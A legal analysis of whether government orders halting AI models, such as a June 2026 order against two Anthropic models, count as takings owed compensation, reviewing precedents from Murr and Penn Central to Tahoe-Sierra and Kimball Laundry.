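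In *Murr v. Wisconsin*, the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the owners' two lots were one property and that the state owed nothing. Under the ruling, judges should ask whether an owner would reasonably expect the law to treat the holdings as one unit. They consider how state and local law divides the land, its physical features, and whether the restricted part adds value to the rest. Before *Murr*, the Court's guidance consisted of "a few cryptic examples", in the words of the Harvard Law Review's comment on the case. Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting, would have used the boundaries drawn by state law in all but exceptional cases.

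Software has no lot lines, so a court would have to adapt these factors. A developer could point out that it names, prices and sells each model separately, and that the June order named two models. The government could answer that the Court has called it circular to define the property by the rule being challenged. It could add that the company's models share chips, staff, code and customers, and that research on one improves the next. A halt may also add value elsewhere in the business by freeing scarce chips for other models. These facts favour treating the company, or at least its whole range of models, as the unit of property.

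Suppose a developer is worth $400 billion, and a permanent order wipes out the entire value of one of its models, which was worth $60 billion. For the middle row of the table, suppose also that the model belongs to a product line worth $150 billion.

| Property the court values | Value before | Value after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The halted model | $60 billion | $0 | 100% |
| The product line | $150 billion | $90 billion | 40% |
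| The whole company | $400 billion | $340 billion | 15% |

The company has lost the same $60 billion in every row. If a third of that business moved to its other models, the loss to the whole company would fall to 10%, close to the figure in *Murr*. Even a 40% loss would be unpromising, since in *Penn Central* the Court cited with approval an earlier decision upholding a zoning law that had cut the value of a plot by 75%. A start-up with a single model would do much better on this factor than a large company that had lost a hundred times as much money, because the start-up's loss would be near 100% with almost any denominator.

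A large developer might try to get the same result by putting each model into its own subsidiary. *Murr* slightly supports this approach, because the two lots had once belonged to different owners, one of them the family's plumbing company, and the rules merged them only when the children came to own both. But the Supreme Court warned about owners who redraw boundaries when they see regulation coming. A court would probably not accept a subsidiary that a developer set up in 2027 with no staff or chips of its own.

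### Investment-backed expectations

This factor protects money an owner spent while reasonably relying on being able to use the property. Developers trained most of today's models when no federal law required permission to build or release one. Government vetting was still voluntary when the June order arrived. A halt also stops something the company is already doing, whereas New York let Grand Central continue as the railway station it had been for 65 years, which counted heavily in the city's favour.

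A court may decide that a business should have expected regulation even if its product was legal when it invested. In *Holliday Amusement v. South Carolina* (2007), an owner of video poker machines had operated legally until the state banned them. A federal appeals court rejected the owner's takings claim, partly because gambling had always been heavily regulated and controversial. In *Chang v. United States* (1988), American engineers lost their contracts with a Libyan oil company when the president imposed sanctions. The engineers had signed while relations with Libya were visibly getting worse, and the Federal Circuit held that they had taken that risk.

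Some of the evidence against AI developers comes from their own statements. They have warned for years that their products could become dangerous, and Anthropic said during the June dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models. Government lawyers would quote such statements to show that the company expected to be stopped one day. Anthropic could answer that it had asked for a fair statutory process, and that nobody expected the government to use export rules instead. That answer is decent for models trained before June 2026, but it will be much weaker for later ones because their developers have seen the government use export rules this way.

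This factor can decide a case alone. It defeated Monsanto's claim over the data submitted after 1978, regardless of how much the company lost.

### The character of the order

The final factor is the vaguest. In *Penn Central* the Court said it would find a taking more readily when the government physically invades property than when it adjusts "the benefits and burdens of economic life to promote the common good". A halt order involves no physical invasion, so this factor initially favours the government.

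Judges also ask whether the government has singled out a few owners to bear a public burden, which the takings clause is meant to prevent. The rule in *Murr* was part of a coordinated federal, state and local effort to protect a river, and it applied to everyone with small neighbouring lots. A letter to one company about two of its models looks much more like singling out. The government would say that it singled out the company because those models posed the danger, and a court that accepted this would probably see little unfairness. The older doctrines of nuisance and public necessity could defeat the claim without any balancing.

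Proving that a halt order was pointless would help a developer's takings claim less than it might hope. In *Lingle v. Chevron* (2005), the Supreme Court held that whether a regulation achieves its aim is a question of due process and is not part of the test for a taking. Anthropic's finding that other models could write the same attack code is good evidence that the June order was unreasonable, but it would support a claim that the order was unlawful more than a claim for compensation.

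### The TikTok law

The closest thing to a test case is TikTok's challenge to a law that President Biden signed in April 2024. The law required the video app's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell it by 19 January 2025 or lose access to the American market. TikTok argued, among other things, that the law would put it out of business in the United States and was therefore a per se taking.

In December 2024 the D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court in Washington, rejected TikTok's takings claim. It reasoned that the law didn't destroy all of TikTok's value, because ByteDance could sell the American business or spin off the whole of TikTok. TikTok had argued that a sale was impractical, largely because China restricted exports of the algorithm that recommends videos. The court attributed that obstacle to China and added that TikTok could still sell its other code, brand, goodwill and large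 user base. The judges applied the total-loss rule without asking whether it covers anything besides land, which leaves AI developers a little room to argue that it does.

TikTok had argued only total loss, so the court never applied the Penn Central test, as a post on the property-law blog inversecondemnation (2024) pointed out. The post also expressed unease about the idea that owners must avoid a taking by giving up what they own. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, as the Congressional Research Service reports, but considered only free speech when it upheld the law in January 2025. The lower court's ruling is therefore the only one on TikTok's takings claim, and no court has decided how the three Penn Central factors apply to such a ban.

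In *TakeTok*, a comment he wrote as a law student at the University of Chicago, Kevin Marien argues that the TikTok ban would not be a taking. He accepts that it would destroy the entire value of TikTok's American business, and he thinks the loss should be measured against that business alone, because no company expects American law to reach its operations elsewhere. But he gives most weight to expectations. He thinks a court should ask whether the government has historically pursued the same end, and whether this kind of company should have expected these particular means. National security is an old reason for restricting trade, and Marien sees a forced sale as little more than an elaborate import ban.

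He would reject a takings claim when the owner suffered a total loss but had only weak expectations. Otherwise, he says, the government would have to compensate drug dealers every time it banned a new designer drug. The example shows that a total loss can't be enough by itself, but not that expectations should always prevail, since a company with a lawful product and no warning is not much like a drug dealer.

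Parts of Marien's argument would help the government in an AI case. He advises courts not to demand close historical precedents before letting governments regulate a young industry, and he thinks American companies that trade abroad should also expect severe restrictions. But his comparison with import bans doesn't explain why a company in San Francisco should expect the government to stop it from serving customers in Ohio.

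The option to sell also matters less for AI. Congress objected to TikTok's owner, so a change of owner would have solved the problem and left ByteDance with the sale price. If officials object to what a model can do, a buyer can't run it either. A sale might help only if they objected to the developer, for example because it guarded the weights badly. TikTok negotiated with the government for more than two years and then had almost nine months to find a buyer, while Anthropic had to comply at once.

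To stop officials from using national security as a pretext, Marien would require them to identify their concerns precisely and explain how the ban addresses them. Anthropic says the June letter left out such details, so under this requirement the government would have needed to supply them in court.

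## Does public danger remove the duty to pay?

A developer that passes one of these tests can still lose if the government acted to protect the public from harm. Government lawyers could rely on the police power, which lets governments regulate for health, safety and welfare, usually without paying those who lose by it. This power covers slow and uncertain harms, but courts disagree about whether it excuses payment when the loss is severe. The lawyers could also plead public necessity, which can let a government use or even destroy property without paying, but only in a real emergency where disaster is imminent.

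### Breweries, cedars and coal

Peter Mugler built a brewery in Salina, Kansas, in 1877, when brewing was legal there. The state then banned alcohol, which cut the brewery's value from $10,000 to at most $2,500. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court held that Kansas owed him nothing, because a valid law against a harmful use of property is not a taking. The owner keeps the property and may use it for any lawful purpose. Mugler had invested under the old law, but the Court said Kansas had never promised to leave that law unchanged. Government lawyers would make the same argument against a developer that trained its models before any licensing law existed.

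In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia let its entomologist order landowners to cut down red cedars near apple orchards because the trees carried cedar rust, a fungus that ruins apples. The owners received $100 towards the cost of felling and could keep the timber, but they got nothing for the loss of the living trees. The Court reasoned that Virginia had to sacrifice either the cedars or the apples, and that doing nothing would also have been a choice. The cedar owners had done nothing wrong. A developer whose model turns out to have a dangerous ability might be equally blameless, but *Miller* suggests that this wouldn't help its claim much.

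In *Keystone Bituminous Coal v. DeBenedictis* (1987), the Court upheld, 5–4, a Pennsylvania law that made mining companies leave about half the coal under homes and certain other buildings to stop the ground from sinking. The law closely resembled one the Court had found to be a taking in *Pennsylvania Coal*. The majority said that a state need not pay for preventing something close to a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's safety or comfort. It also noted that the companies had to leave less than 2% of their coal in the ground, so it isn't clear how much the danger alone contributed to the result.

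Five years later, in *Lucas*, the Court limited this reasoning. Justice Scalia pointed out that almost any restriction can be described as either preventing a harm or securing a benefit. The *Lucas* exception therefore depends on existing property or nuisance law, and a state can't invoke it just by declaring a use harmful. In Scalia's example, the government could order the removal of a nuclear power station that turns out to sit on an earthquake fault without paying the owner, even if nobody knew about the fault when the station was built.

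Government lawyers in an AI case would surely use that example, since a test that reveals a dangerous ability is a little like discovering an earthquake fault. They would still have to show that nuisance law covers AI models. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it refused to extend public nuisance to making and selling a lawful product. Scalia also wrote that it counts against the government if similar owners may continue the same use. Anthropic's finding that other models could write the same attack code would be useful evidence on that point.

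The *Lucas* limit applies only to a total loss of value. If the model keeps some value, a court weighs the danger as part of the character factor in the *Penn Central* test and does not need to find a nuisance.

Federal orders raise another difficulty because the general police power belongs to the states, and Congress has only the powers the Constitution lists. The Supreme Court largely resolved this difficulty in *Hamilton v. Kentucky Distilleries* (1919), a wartime prohibition case. It held that if a state could impose a restriction without paying, the federal government could impose a similar one for a purpose within its own powers.

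### Fires and invading armies

The public necessity doctrine comes from the law of firefighting. In *Bowditch v. Boston* (1879), the Supreme Court denied payment for a building that was not yet burning when firefighters demolished it to stop a nearby fire from spreading.

The main wartime case is *United States v. Caltex* (1952). On 25 December 1941, with Japanese forces advancing on Manila, the US Army requisitioned oil companies' storage depots there. Two days later it told the companies to destroy the remaining fuel and the vital parts of the plants, and on 31 December soldiers finished the demolition as Japanese troops entered the area. The Army later paid for fuel and transport equipment but not for the depots. The companies pointed out that the Army had deliberately selected and seized their property before destroying it. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the government still owed them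 nothing for the depots, because the Army had acted to keep them from the enemy. Justices Douglas and Black dissented (Oregon State University, *The Takings Clause*).

Lower courts sometimes treated the label "firefighting" as enough by itself to defeat a takings claim, until the Federal Circuit corrected them in *TrinCo Investment Co. v. United States* (2013). In 2008, while wildfires burned in a California national forest, the US Forest Service lit its own fires to use up timber that might feed them. These fires burned 1,782 acres belonging to TrinCo and a family trust. The owners valued the lost timber at about $6.6 million and said the wildfires would never have reached it. The trial court dismissed the claim because the government had been fighting a fire.

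The Federal Circuit revived the claim. The judges said the necessity defence requires an actual emergency, an imminent danger and a response that is actually necessary. They noted that only about 2% of the forest was burning, and asked why the Forest Service had to burn private timber when it had so much of its own.

The parties were still disputing the facts in February 2017, nearly nine years after the fires, when the U.S. Court of Federal Claims refused to rule for either side without a trial in *TrinCo Investment Company et al v. USA* (2017). According to Midpage, a legal research service, the owners argued that a response is necessary only if it is the sole feasible option. The government argued that it need only be reasonable given what was known at the time. Shapiro (2026), a former Justice Department lawyer, describes continuing confusion over how to judge takings claims arising from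 fires.

### What evidence would show an AI emergency?

*TrinCo* requires evidence of a particular danger at a particular time. If criminals were using a model to attack hospital networks, and switching it off would stop them, the situation would look much like the burning street in *Bowditch*. If hackers working for a foreign state had broken into a data centre and were about to copy a model's weights, an order to delete the weights would resemble the demolition in *Caltex*.

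Most evidence about AI danger is less direct. A laboratory test may show that a model can help with an attack without showing that anyone is about to use it that way. A court would want to know who has access to the model, whether attackers could get the same help elsewhere and whether a filter would solve the problem. An expert forecast that AI may cause a catastrophe within ten years is even weaker evidence. A 5% chance of an enormous disaster may be an excellent reason to regulate, but in necessity cases courts ask whether the harm is imminent, and they have no rule for multiplying a small probability by a very large loss.

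The defence can succeed even when experts disagree. In *Mitchell v. Harmony* (1851), a case about goods the US Army had seized from a trader during the war with Mexico, the Supreme Court said that judges should consider the facts as they appeared to the officer at the time. An officer with reasonable grounds to believe that the danger was immediate would be protected even if the information behind that belief proved false. The trader won because the jury found no such emergency. Applied to AI, this approach would let officials act on one expert's warning while others disagreed, provided that the warning concerned an immediate danger and the officials had reason to trust it.

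Based on what both sides have made public, the June 2026 order would be hard to defend as a necessity. The reported jailbreak might justify alarm on the first evening, but the government would have to explain why it couldn't wait for Anthropic's new filter or restrict only the relevant requests. Classified evidence might change this conclusion, but the government would have to find a way to put it before the court.

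### The gold mines

The closest precedent for a halt order, the U.S. Supreme Court's 1958 decision in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co*, did not involve a dangerous product. It concerned Limitation Order L-208, issued on 8 October 1942 by the War Production Board, which allocated resources for the war. Copper and similar metals, mining machinery and skilled miners were all scarce. The board regarded gold mines as nonessential and had already cut off their supply of new equipment. L-208 required them to stop breaking new ore within seven days and to cease all operations except basic maintenance within 60 days. It exempted small mines. The board revoked the order on 30 June 1945.

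The owners claimed that the government had taken their right to mine gold while the order was in force. In 1956 the Court of Claims, which then tried such cases, found that six companies deserved compensation. It rejected three others' claims because they hadn't shown they had enough machinery and supplies to keep operating without the order. The government estimated that it could owe $30 million to $60 million in total.

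The Supreme Court held that the government owed the owners nothing. The government had not occupied or used the mines and did not need the gold. It only wanted to stop the mines from using up equipment and labour. The owners stressed that L-208 banned mining outright, but the Court thought that a ban on using the machinery would also have closed the mines. Citing *Mugler*, it said that losing the most profitable use of property is not necessarily a taking. It also relied heavily on the war, calling temporary economic restrictions "insignificant" compared with the uncompensated loss of life and freedom in wartime.

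The owners also called the order irrational. Its preamble referred to saving materials, but the main aim was to get gold miners to work in copper mines, and few of them did. The Court admitted that the number who moved was disappointing but found that officials had made a careful decision for a proper purpose. It added in a footnote that the normal remedy for an arbitrary order is an injunction.

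Justice Harlan, dissenting, pointed out that L-208 was the only American order of the Second World War that expressly closed a lawful and productive industry. The government had no legal power to make civilians change jobs, so in his view it shut the mines to get the same result. He argued that this gave the government everything it wanted from the mines, exactly as if it had seized them and left them idle. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the government had to pay after seizing a coal mine to prevent a strike. Harlan objected to making payment depend on "the ceremonial step of planting the American flag" at the mine. He also distinguished wartime price and rent controls, which applied across the country, from an order aimed at a few businesses.

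Justice Frankfurter dissented for a different reason. He wanted the lower court to decide whether a 1952 act of Congress, which let owners sue over L-208 after the normal deadline, also promised them money. The majority read the act as only lifting the deadline, partly because Congress had repeatedly failed to pass bills to compensate the owners.

A typical AI halt order would share the features that mattered most to the majority. Officials would forbid an activity, but they would let the company keep its property and would not use the product themselves. The cases would be most similar if officials stopped training runs to free chips or electricity for defence work. A developer already short of chips or power would also have to prove that it could have kept going without the order. Three of the mining companies lost because they could not prove this.

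The developer's best answer is that the Court was writing about a total war, in which the government was drafting men and rationing almost everything. That reasoning is much less persuasive for a peacetime order. L-208 also covered most of an industry, whereas the June 2026 order named a single developer. Finally, a model withdrawn for nearly three years would be obsolete when it returned, while ore left underground in 1942 was still there in 1945, though some mines may have suffered lasting damage.

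In his dissent, Harlan accepted the decisions on wartime prohibition partly because Congress had reason to think that alcohol made soldiers and defence workers less efficient, whereas nobody had found gold mining harmful. If Congress passed a law declaring certain AI models dangerous, a judge could therefore agree with his reasoning and still deny the developer compensation. A developer could more easily use that reasoning to challenge an order based on general export law.

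### Sanctions

Courts are also reluctant to award compensation when the government acts for reasons of foreign policy. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), an American engineering company was owed more than $3 million by Iran's atomic energy agency and had obtained court orders freezing Iranian assets. To free the American hostages in Tehran, the president cancelled those orders and moved such claims to an international tribunal. The Supreme Court held that cancelling the orders was not a taking, because the company had obtained them under a licence that the president could revoke. It left open whether suspending the underlying claim might be a taking.

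George Paradissiotis, a Cypriot businessman, held stock options in an American oil company. The Treasury treated him as an agent of the Libyan government, so he couldn't legally exercise the options before they expired. In *Paradissiotis v. United States* (2002), the Federal Circuit held that this was not a taking, since valid national security measures often damage private contracts. The decision would help the government most with an order about foreign customers or investors. It would help less with an order about property that an American developer created and uses at home.

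### Pandemic closures and evictions

In the spring of 2020, the city of Columbus, Mississippi, closed businesses it considered nonessential, including a tanning salon, to slow the spread of COVID-19. The salon sued, and in *Golden Glow Tanning Salon v. City of Columbus* (2022) the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected its takings claim because the salon hadn't lost all economically beneficial use of its property. Like a halted developer, the salon kept its premises and equipment but couldn't serve customers. The court therefore didn't need to decide whether danger alone can excuse a government from paying for a taking.

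The landlords in *Darby Development v. United States* (2024) did better. During the pandemic, the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) barred them from evicting many tenants who couldn't pay their rent. The Federal Circuit let the landlords' claim proceed because they alleged that the government had forced them to let people occupy their property. The CDC's health reasons were much the same as the city's in *Golden Glow*, so the results differed because of what the government did to the property. In June 2025 the government was still contesting *Darby* before the full Federal Circuit. An AI company ordered to stop serving customers is more like the salon, but one ordered to host a government agency's model on its own servers could compare itself to the landlords.

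The Eighth Circuit rejected a similar claim over an ordinary safety closure. According to inversecondemnation's *SWAT takings*, a city closed a business called reVamped after a fire and several citations for code violations, and the court held that the closure was not a regulatory taking. The owners then asked the Supreme Court to review the decision.

### Police raids

Recent cases on whether danger removes the duty to pay have mostly concerned police who wreck innocent people's property. In July 2020 an armed fugitive hid in Vicki Baker's house in McKinney, Texas. Police fired dozens of tear gas grenades into it and blew open the doors. Everyone agreed that the police had acted properly, but a jury later awarded Baker nearly $60,000. The Fifth Circuit overturned the award in *Baker v. City of McKinney* (2023), holding that the Fifth Amendment did not require the city to pay if the damage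 was objectively necessary in an active emergency to prevent imminent harm to people.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Baker's appeal in *Baker v. City of McKinney*. In a statement joined by Justice Gorsuch, Justice Sotomayor (2024) called the question serious and unresolved. She noted that the city would undoubtedly have paid Baker if it had flattened her house to build a park. She also distinguished necessary destruction from inevitable destruction. The oil depots in *Caltex* would have fallen to the enemy anyway, but Baker's house would have survived if the police had stayed outside. If the Court adopts that distinction, most halted developers will be in Baker's position, because their models would have kept earning money without the order. A developer whose weights were about to be stolen would be closer to the oil companies' position.

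Courts of appeals disagree about the wider police power. The table follows the Ninth Circuit's *Pena v. City of Los Angeles* (2025). In that case, the court rejected a claim by the owner of a print shop that police had filled with tear gas during a 13-hour standoff.

| Federal appeals court | Does the police power excuse payment for destroyed property? |
|---|---|
| Seventh Circuit | Yes, because the clause applies only when government uses its power to acquire property |
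| Third and Tenth Circuits | Yes, but only in unpublished rulings |
| Fifth Circuit | Only when the destruction is objectively necessary in an active emergency |
| Ninth Circuit | Yes when police act reasonably in the necessary defence of public safety; wider question left open |
| Sixth Circuit | Not automatically, but police making a lawful arrest with reasonable force need not pay |
| Fourth Circuit | Not automatically |

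The Federal Circuit matters most to AI developers because it hears appeals in large claims against the federal government, but its position is unclear. In *Acadia Technology v. United States* (2006), customs officers had held imported computer parts for more than four years because they suspected the markings were counterfeit. The importer lost, but the court said the government cannot avoid payment merely by invoking the police power. *AmeriSource v. United States* (2008) looks less favourable to owners. Prosecutors held an innocent wholesaler's drugs as evidence until they expired, and the court found no taking. The Ninth Circuit cites *Acadia* as rejecting a general police-power exemption, while Sotomayor's statement cites *AmeriSource* as accepting one. A developer whose model became obsolete during a halt would have to explain why its loss differed from the wholesaler's.

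The Supreme Court again left the question unsettled on 19 October 2026, when it refused to hear Pena's case and two others. Reason's *Police destroyed their homes and businesses* (2026) reports that Sotomayor, again joined by Gorsuch, complained that few courts explain where a police power exception comes from.

Owners have done better under state constitutions. The Fifth Circuit (2026) upheld Baker's right to claim compensation under the Texas Constitution after her federal claim failed, and the Institute for Justice's *Appeals Court Upholds Ruling That City Must Compensate Innocent Woman* (2026) reports that McKinney must now pay her. The Texas Constitution expressly covers property that the government damages or destroys. In September 2026 the Georgia Supreme Court ruled for Blue 42 Organics, a licensed hemp grower. Capitol Beat reports that low-flying police aircraft did an estimated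 $37,000 of damage to its crop. The court held that police power doesn't automatically protect Georgia from such a claim. These rulings could help a developer against a state that halted its model, but not against a federal order.

### Bump stocks

The federal ban on bump stocks is closer to a deletion order. A bump stock helps a semi-automatic rifle fire much faster. After a gunman used them to kill 58 people in Las Vegas in 2017, the Justice Department decided that bump stocks counted as machine guns under existing law, so owners had to destroy them or hand them in.

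In *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), the Federal Circuit rejected bump stock owners' claim for compensation, holding that their rights had always been subject to the existing ban on machine guns and to a federal agency's authority to interpret it. The court did not rely on a general police power exemption. In 2024, however, the Supreme Court ruled in *Garland v. Cargill* that bump stocks are not machine guns.

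In June 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas allowed a new claim to proceed in *Lane v. United States*. Brian Lane said he had lost three bump stocks without payment. The government argued that *Cargill* had ended any liability for a taking by striking down the rule, but the judge disagreed, citing *Darby*. The government also argued that the rule was an exercise of police power, but withdrew the point in its reply. The judge had already rejected the idea that federal officials had such a power over bump stocks. The ruling only lets Lane try to prove his case.

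The reasoning in *McCutchen* would help the government in a dispute like the one over Fable 5. Its lawyers could argue that export law had always limited what Anthropic could do with its models, so the June order took nothing the company owned. But that argument depends on export law covering access to a chatbot. If a court held that it does not, Anthropic could answer, as Lane did, that the limit on its property had never existed.

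### Does the argument prove too much?

Officials can describe almost any halt order as protection against harm. If that description were enough, a government could cite a risk of cyberattacks, delete a company's only model and owe nothing. In a brief supporting Baker, the Pacific Legal Foundation (2024), a group that litigates for property owners, argued that only the most extreme emergencies justify departing from the text of the takings clause.

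This objection works well against the Seventh Circuit's rule, which depends only on what kind of power the government used. That rule is also hard to reconcile with *Pennsylvania Coal*, where the Supreme Court found a taking despite the state's safety aim. The narrower defences are easier to justify because a government can fail to prove them. The Forest Service couldn't get the *TrinCo* case dismissed even though a real wildfire was nearby. Under *Lucas*, a state must show that its prohibition was already part of existing law.

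The objection still has force when judges accept the government's account too readily. The majority in *Central Eureka* gave the War Production Board credit for its intentions, even though few miners moved to copper. A court that knew little about AI might likewise accept a vague warning about national security. The court could test that warning against what officials did. In June they let selected users return to Mythos 5 while Fable 5, which had heavier safeguards, stayed off. The government could say that the danger came from public access, but it would then have to show why Fable 5 needed a complete shutdown when similar models remained on sale.

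## Do temporary halts count, and how much would be owed?

The June 2026 suspension lasted less than three weeks. A government that lifts an order that quickly will argue that it owes nothing. The Supreme Court has rejected that as a blanket rule, but it has also refused to treat every short ban as a taking. Even a developer that proves a taking may collect much less than it lost, because compensation for a temporary taking is usually a fair rent.

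### Paying for a ban that has ended

The main authority for compensation for temporary halts is the U.S. Supreme Court's *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church of Glendale v. County of Los Angeles* (1987). After a flood destroyed the buildings at a church's campground, Los Angeles County passed an interim ordinance that banned construction in the flood zone. The church said it had lost all use of the land and asked for compensation. The California courts refused because state law gave owners nothing for the period before a court found a rule excessive.

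The Supreme Court disagreed, 6–3. It held that once a regulation has taken all use of a property, the government must pay for the time the regulation was in force, even if it later repeals it. The justices relied on cases from the Second World War, when the government had paid for buildings it occupied for a few years or less. An owner can't insist on the price of a permanent taking if the government ends the regulation. Officials who lose in court can therefore reduce the bill by lifting a halt order.

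The decision gives developers only limited help. The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the ordinance was a taking, and ruled only on the remedy. It left open whether the county could defend the ban as a safety rule, and its ruling did not cover "normal delays" in getting permits. When the case returned to the California courts, they found no taking. A developer waiting for a licence would have to show that its delay was not normal, and a developer whose model had failed a safety test would have to answer the safety defence.

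The Court also repeated that owners normally bear any change in their property's value while officials are deciding what to do. If customers leave because Congress is debating a ban, the developer probably can't recover that loss from the government.

### The Lake Tahoe moratorium

Many AI halts would be pauses for study, like the one in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). In 1981 a planning agency stopped nearly all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe while it worked out how to keep algae from clouding the water. Two successive bans lasted a total of 32 months. Owners of about 400 vacant lots argued that the agency had taken the entire value of their land for those 32 months, so the total-loss rule from *Lucas* should apply.

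The Court rejected this argument, 6–3. It reasoned that ownership extends over time as well as space, so a judge must consider the owner's whole interest, not just the months of the ban. A temporary ban doesn't make land worthless, because the land "will recover value as soon as the prohibition is lifted". The Court refused to adopt a fixed rule in either direction. It accepted that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism", but noted that the trial judge had found 32 months reasonable for this plan. A moratorium's length is one factor to weigh with the others in the *Penn Central* test.

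The Court also worried that if officials had to pay for every delay, they might rush their plans or give up on moratoria, and landowners would hurry to build before new rules arrived. The same could happen in AI if a government had to pay for each week of safety testing. The Court also thought that a general pause is less likely to single out individual owners, but that reasoning doesn't support an order against one company.

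Chief Justice Rehnquist, dissenting, thought the word "temporary" meant little. A court injunction had followed the two bans, so by his count the owners could not build for almost six years, while the supposedly permanent ban in *Lucas* had lasted less than two. He added that if the agency had leased the lots for that time, it would have had to pay rent. His objection fits an AI order that lasts "until further notice", because nobody knows at the start whether it will last days or years.

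The Tahoe owners had also lost under the *Penn Central* test at trial, and they didn't appeal on that point. The trial judge noted that owners there held their lots for an average of 25 years before building a house, so a few years' delay disrupted few plans. An AI developer is in a better position on this point because it starts selling a model as soon as the model is ready, and it can show a court the customers it had on the day of the order.

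### Six years of flooding

A temporary interference can do permanent damage. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Arkansas Game and Fish Commission v. United States* (2012) concerned 23,000 acres of forest that a state agency managed for hunting and timber. From 1993 to 2000, the US Army Corps of Engineers changed the timing of water releases from an upstream dam to give farmers a longer harvest. The changes repeatedly flooded the forest during its growing season and weakened the roots of the oaks. When a moderate drought came, the trees died in huge numbers. The trial court found that six years of flooding had done far more than six times the harm of one year, and awarded the agency $5.7 million for lost timber and restoration.

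The Federal Circuit reversed the award because the flooding had been temporary. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning and sent the case back for the lower court to consider the government's other objections. It listed what judges should weigh when a regulation or a physical invasion interferes with property for a time:

- how long the interference lasts
- whether the government intended the harm or could have foreseen it
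- the character of the land
- the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations
- how severe the interference is

A halted developer can create evidence that its losses were foreseeable by sending officials a dated estimate of them in the first week. The trial court used the Arkansas agency's repeated complaints to the Corps as similar evidence that the Corps could have foreseen the damage.

The decision also matters when officials keep renewing a short order. The government's lawyers conceded that a long enough series of "nominally temporary" but identical actions might be a taking. Twelve consecutive 30-day halts, for example, would look much more like a one-year ban than twelve minor delays.

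### Borrowing a coal mine and a laundry

When the government takes possession of property, it usually has to pay, even if it soon gives the property back. In two Supreme Court cases about wartime mines, whether the government took possession mattered far more than how long it intervened. In *Pewee Coal*, the government held a mine from May to October 1943 to avert a national strike. It flew the American flag, put up signs reading "United States Property!" and had the mine's managers run it as government agents. All nine justices agreed that this was a taking. The War Production Board, by contrast, kept gold mines shut for nearly three years without taking possession, and in *Central Eureka* the Court awarded their owners nothing.

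The trial court still awarded the coal company only $2,241.26, mostly for wage increases that a federal labour board had recommended, although the mine lost $36,128.96 while the government held it. The company didn't appeal. The Supreme Court upheld the award by five votes to four, but no single reason had majority support. Four justices thought that a government running a business should bear its losses like any other proprietor. Justice Reed, who supplied the fifth vote, would have made the government pay only for losses that its own actions had caused. His view would matter if the government seized an AI company that was already losing money.

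The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) gives the fullest account of how to value a temporary taking. In November 1942 the Army took over a family laundry in Omaha to wash soldiers' clothes, and kept it until March 1946. The company had no other plant, so it stopped serving its customers. A jury awarded it $70,000 a year in rent and about $46,000 for damage to the machinery beyond normal wear.

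The company wanted the plant's market value when the Army arrived minus its value when the Army left. The Court instead chose the rent a tenant would probably have paid in a free bargain. It pointed out that the company's method would give an owner nothing if prices held steady while the Army was there. A halted AI developer might prefer the method the Court rejected, because it would cover any fall in a model's value while rivals caught up.

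### Can three weeks cost more in AI than in land?

The *Tahoe-Sierra* majority assumed that property regains its value when a ban ends. A vacant lot will be much the same after three years, but an AI model may no longer have a market. The blogger jhallard writes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that the leaders in public rankings change within weeks or even days, and that American laboratories led Chinese ones by about seven months in early 2026. This turnover suggests that a developer can charge extra for having the best model only briefly. Rankings are only a rough guide to sales, though, because a business that has built its software around one model won't switch every time another scores higher.

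If a model has six months before a better one replaces it, a 19-day halt uses up about a tenth of that time. At Lake Tahoe, the 32-month halt was also about a tenth of the 25 years that a typical owner waited before building. A three-week halt on an AI model can therefore plausibly matter as much as a halt of several years on building, though the Tahoe owners lost their case.

None of the property at issue in *First English*, *Tahoe-Sierra* or *Arkansas Game and Fish* went out of date as quickly as an AI model does. *Arkansas Game and Fish* is the most useful precedent for a developer, because the Supreme Court accepted that damage can outlast the interference that caused it and grow out of proportion to how long the interference lasts. But the flooding in that case physically killed trees, whereas a halt leaves a model's weights unchanged. The wholesaler in *AmeriSource* had a simpler argument,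 since its drugs expired while prosecutors held them, and the Federal Circuit still found no taking. No decision discussed here squarely accepts that a short ban is a taking because the product goes out of date.

### What the government pays for

Just compensation normally means fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. In *Kimball Laundry* the Court explained that compensation covers only value the owner could transfer to someone else. An owner's special attachment to a property doesn't raise the amount owed, and neither does the government's special need for it.

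Companies rarely sell the weights of their best models, so there are few prices to compare. The Court said that judges may then use other evidence, including what the property is worth to its owner, if that suggests what another owner in the same position would pay. For a model, the obvious evidence is its expected profits, the fees in any licensing deals and the cost of training a replacement. Training costs could mislead in either direction, because a failed model may have been expensive to train, and a rival may be able to match a successful one for less a few months later.

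The government usually doesn't pay for consequential losses, which are harms that follow from a taking but aren't part of the property taken. An owner who loses a shop is paid for the building but not for moving costs or lost customers. The usual justification is that the government hasn't taken the business, which can reopen elsewhere. Courts have applied the rule even when the owner couldn't reopen elsewhere.

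Courts have made some exceptions for temporary possession. In *United States v. General Motors* (1945), the federal government had used a wartime order to take over a building the carmaker was renting, initially for about a year. The company had to clear out its stock and dismantle its storage bins within days. The U.S. Supreme Court let it use the cost of moving out as evidence of what a temporary tenant would have to pay, but excluded compensation for harm to its business. A developer that had to clear its models off servers the government had temporarily taken over could make the same argument about its moving costs.

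*Kimball Laundry* went further, by a 5–4 vote. The Court held that the Army had in effect also taken the laundry's "trade routes," meaning its customer lists and its hold on those customers' business. The Army never served the customers, but the company couldn't sensibly open a second laundry while waiting to get the first one back. The government therefore owed whatever a buyer would have paid for the temporary use of the trade routes. Justice Douglas dissented, arguing that the routes were useless to the Army.

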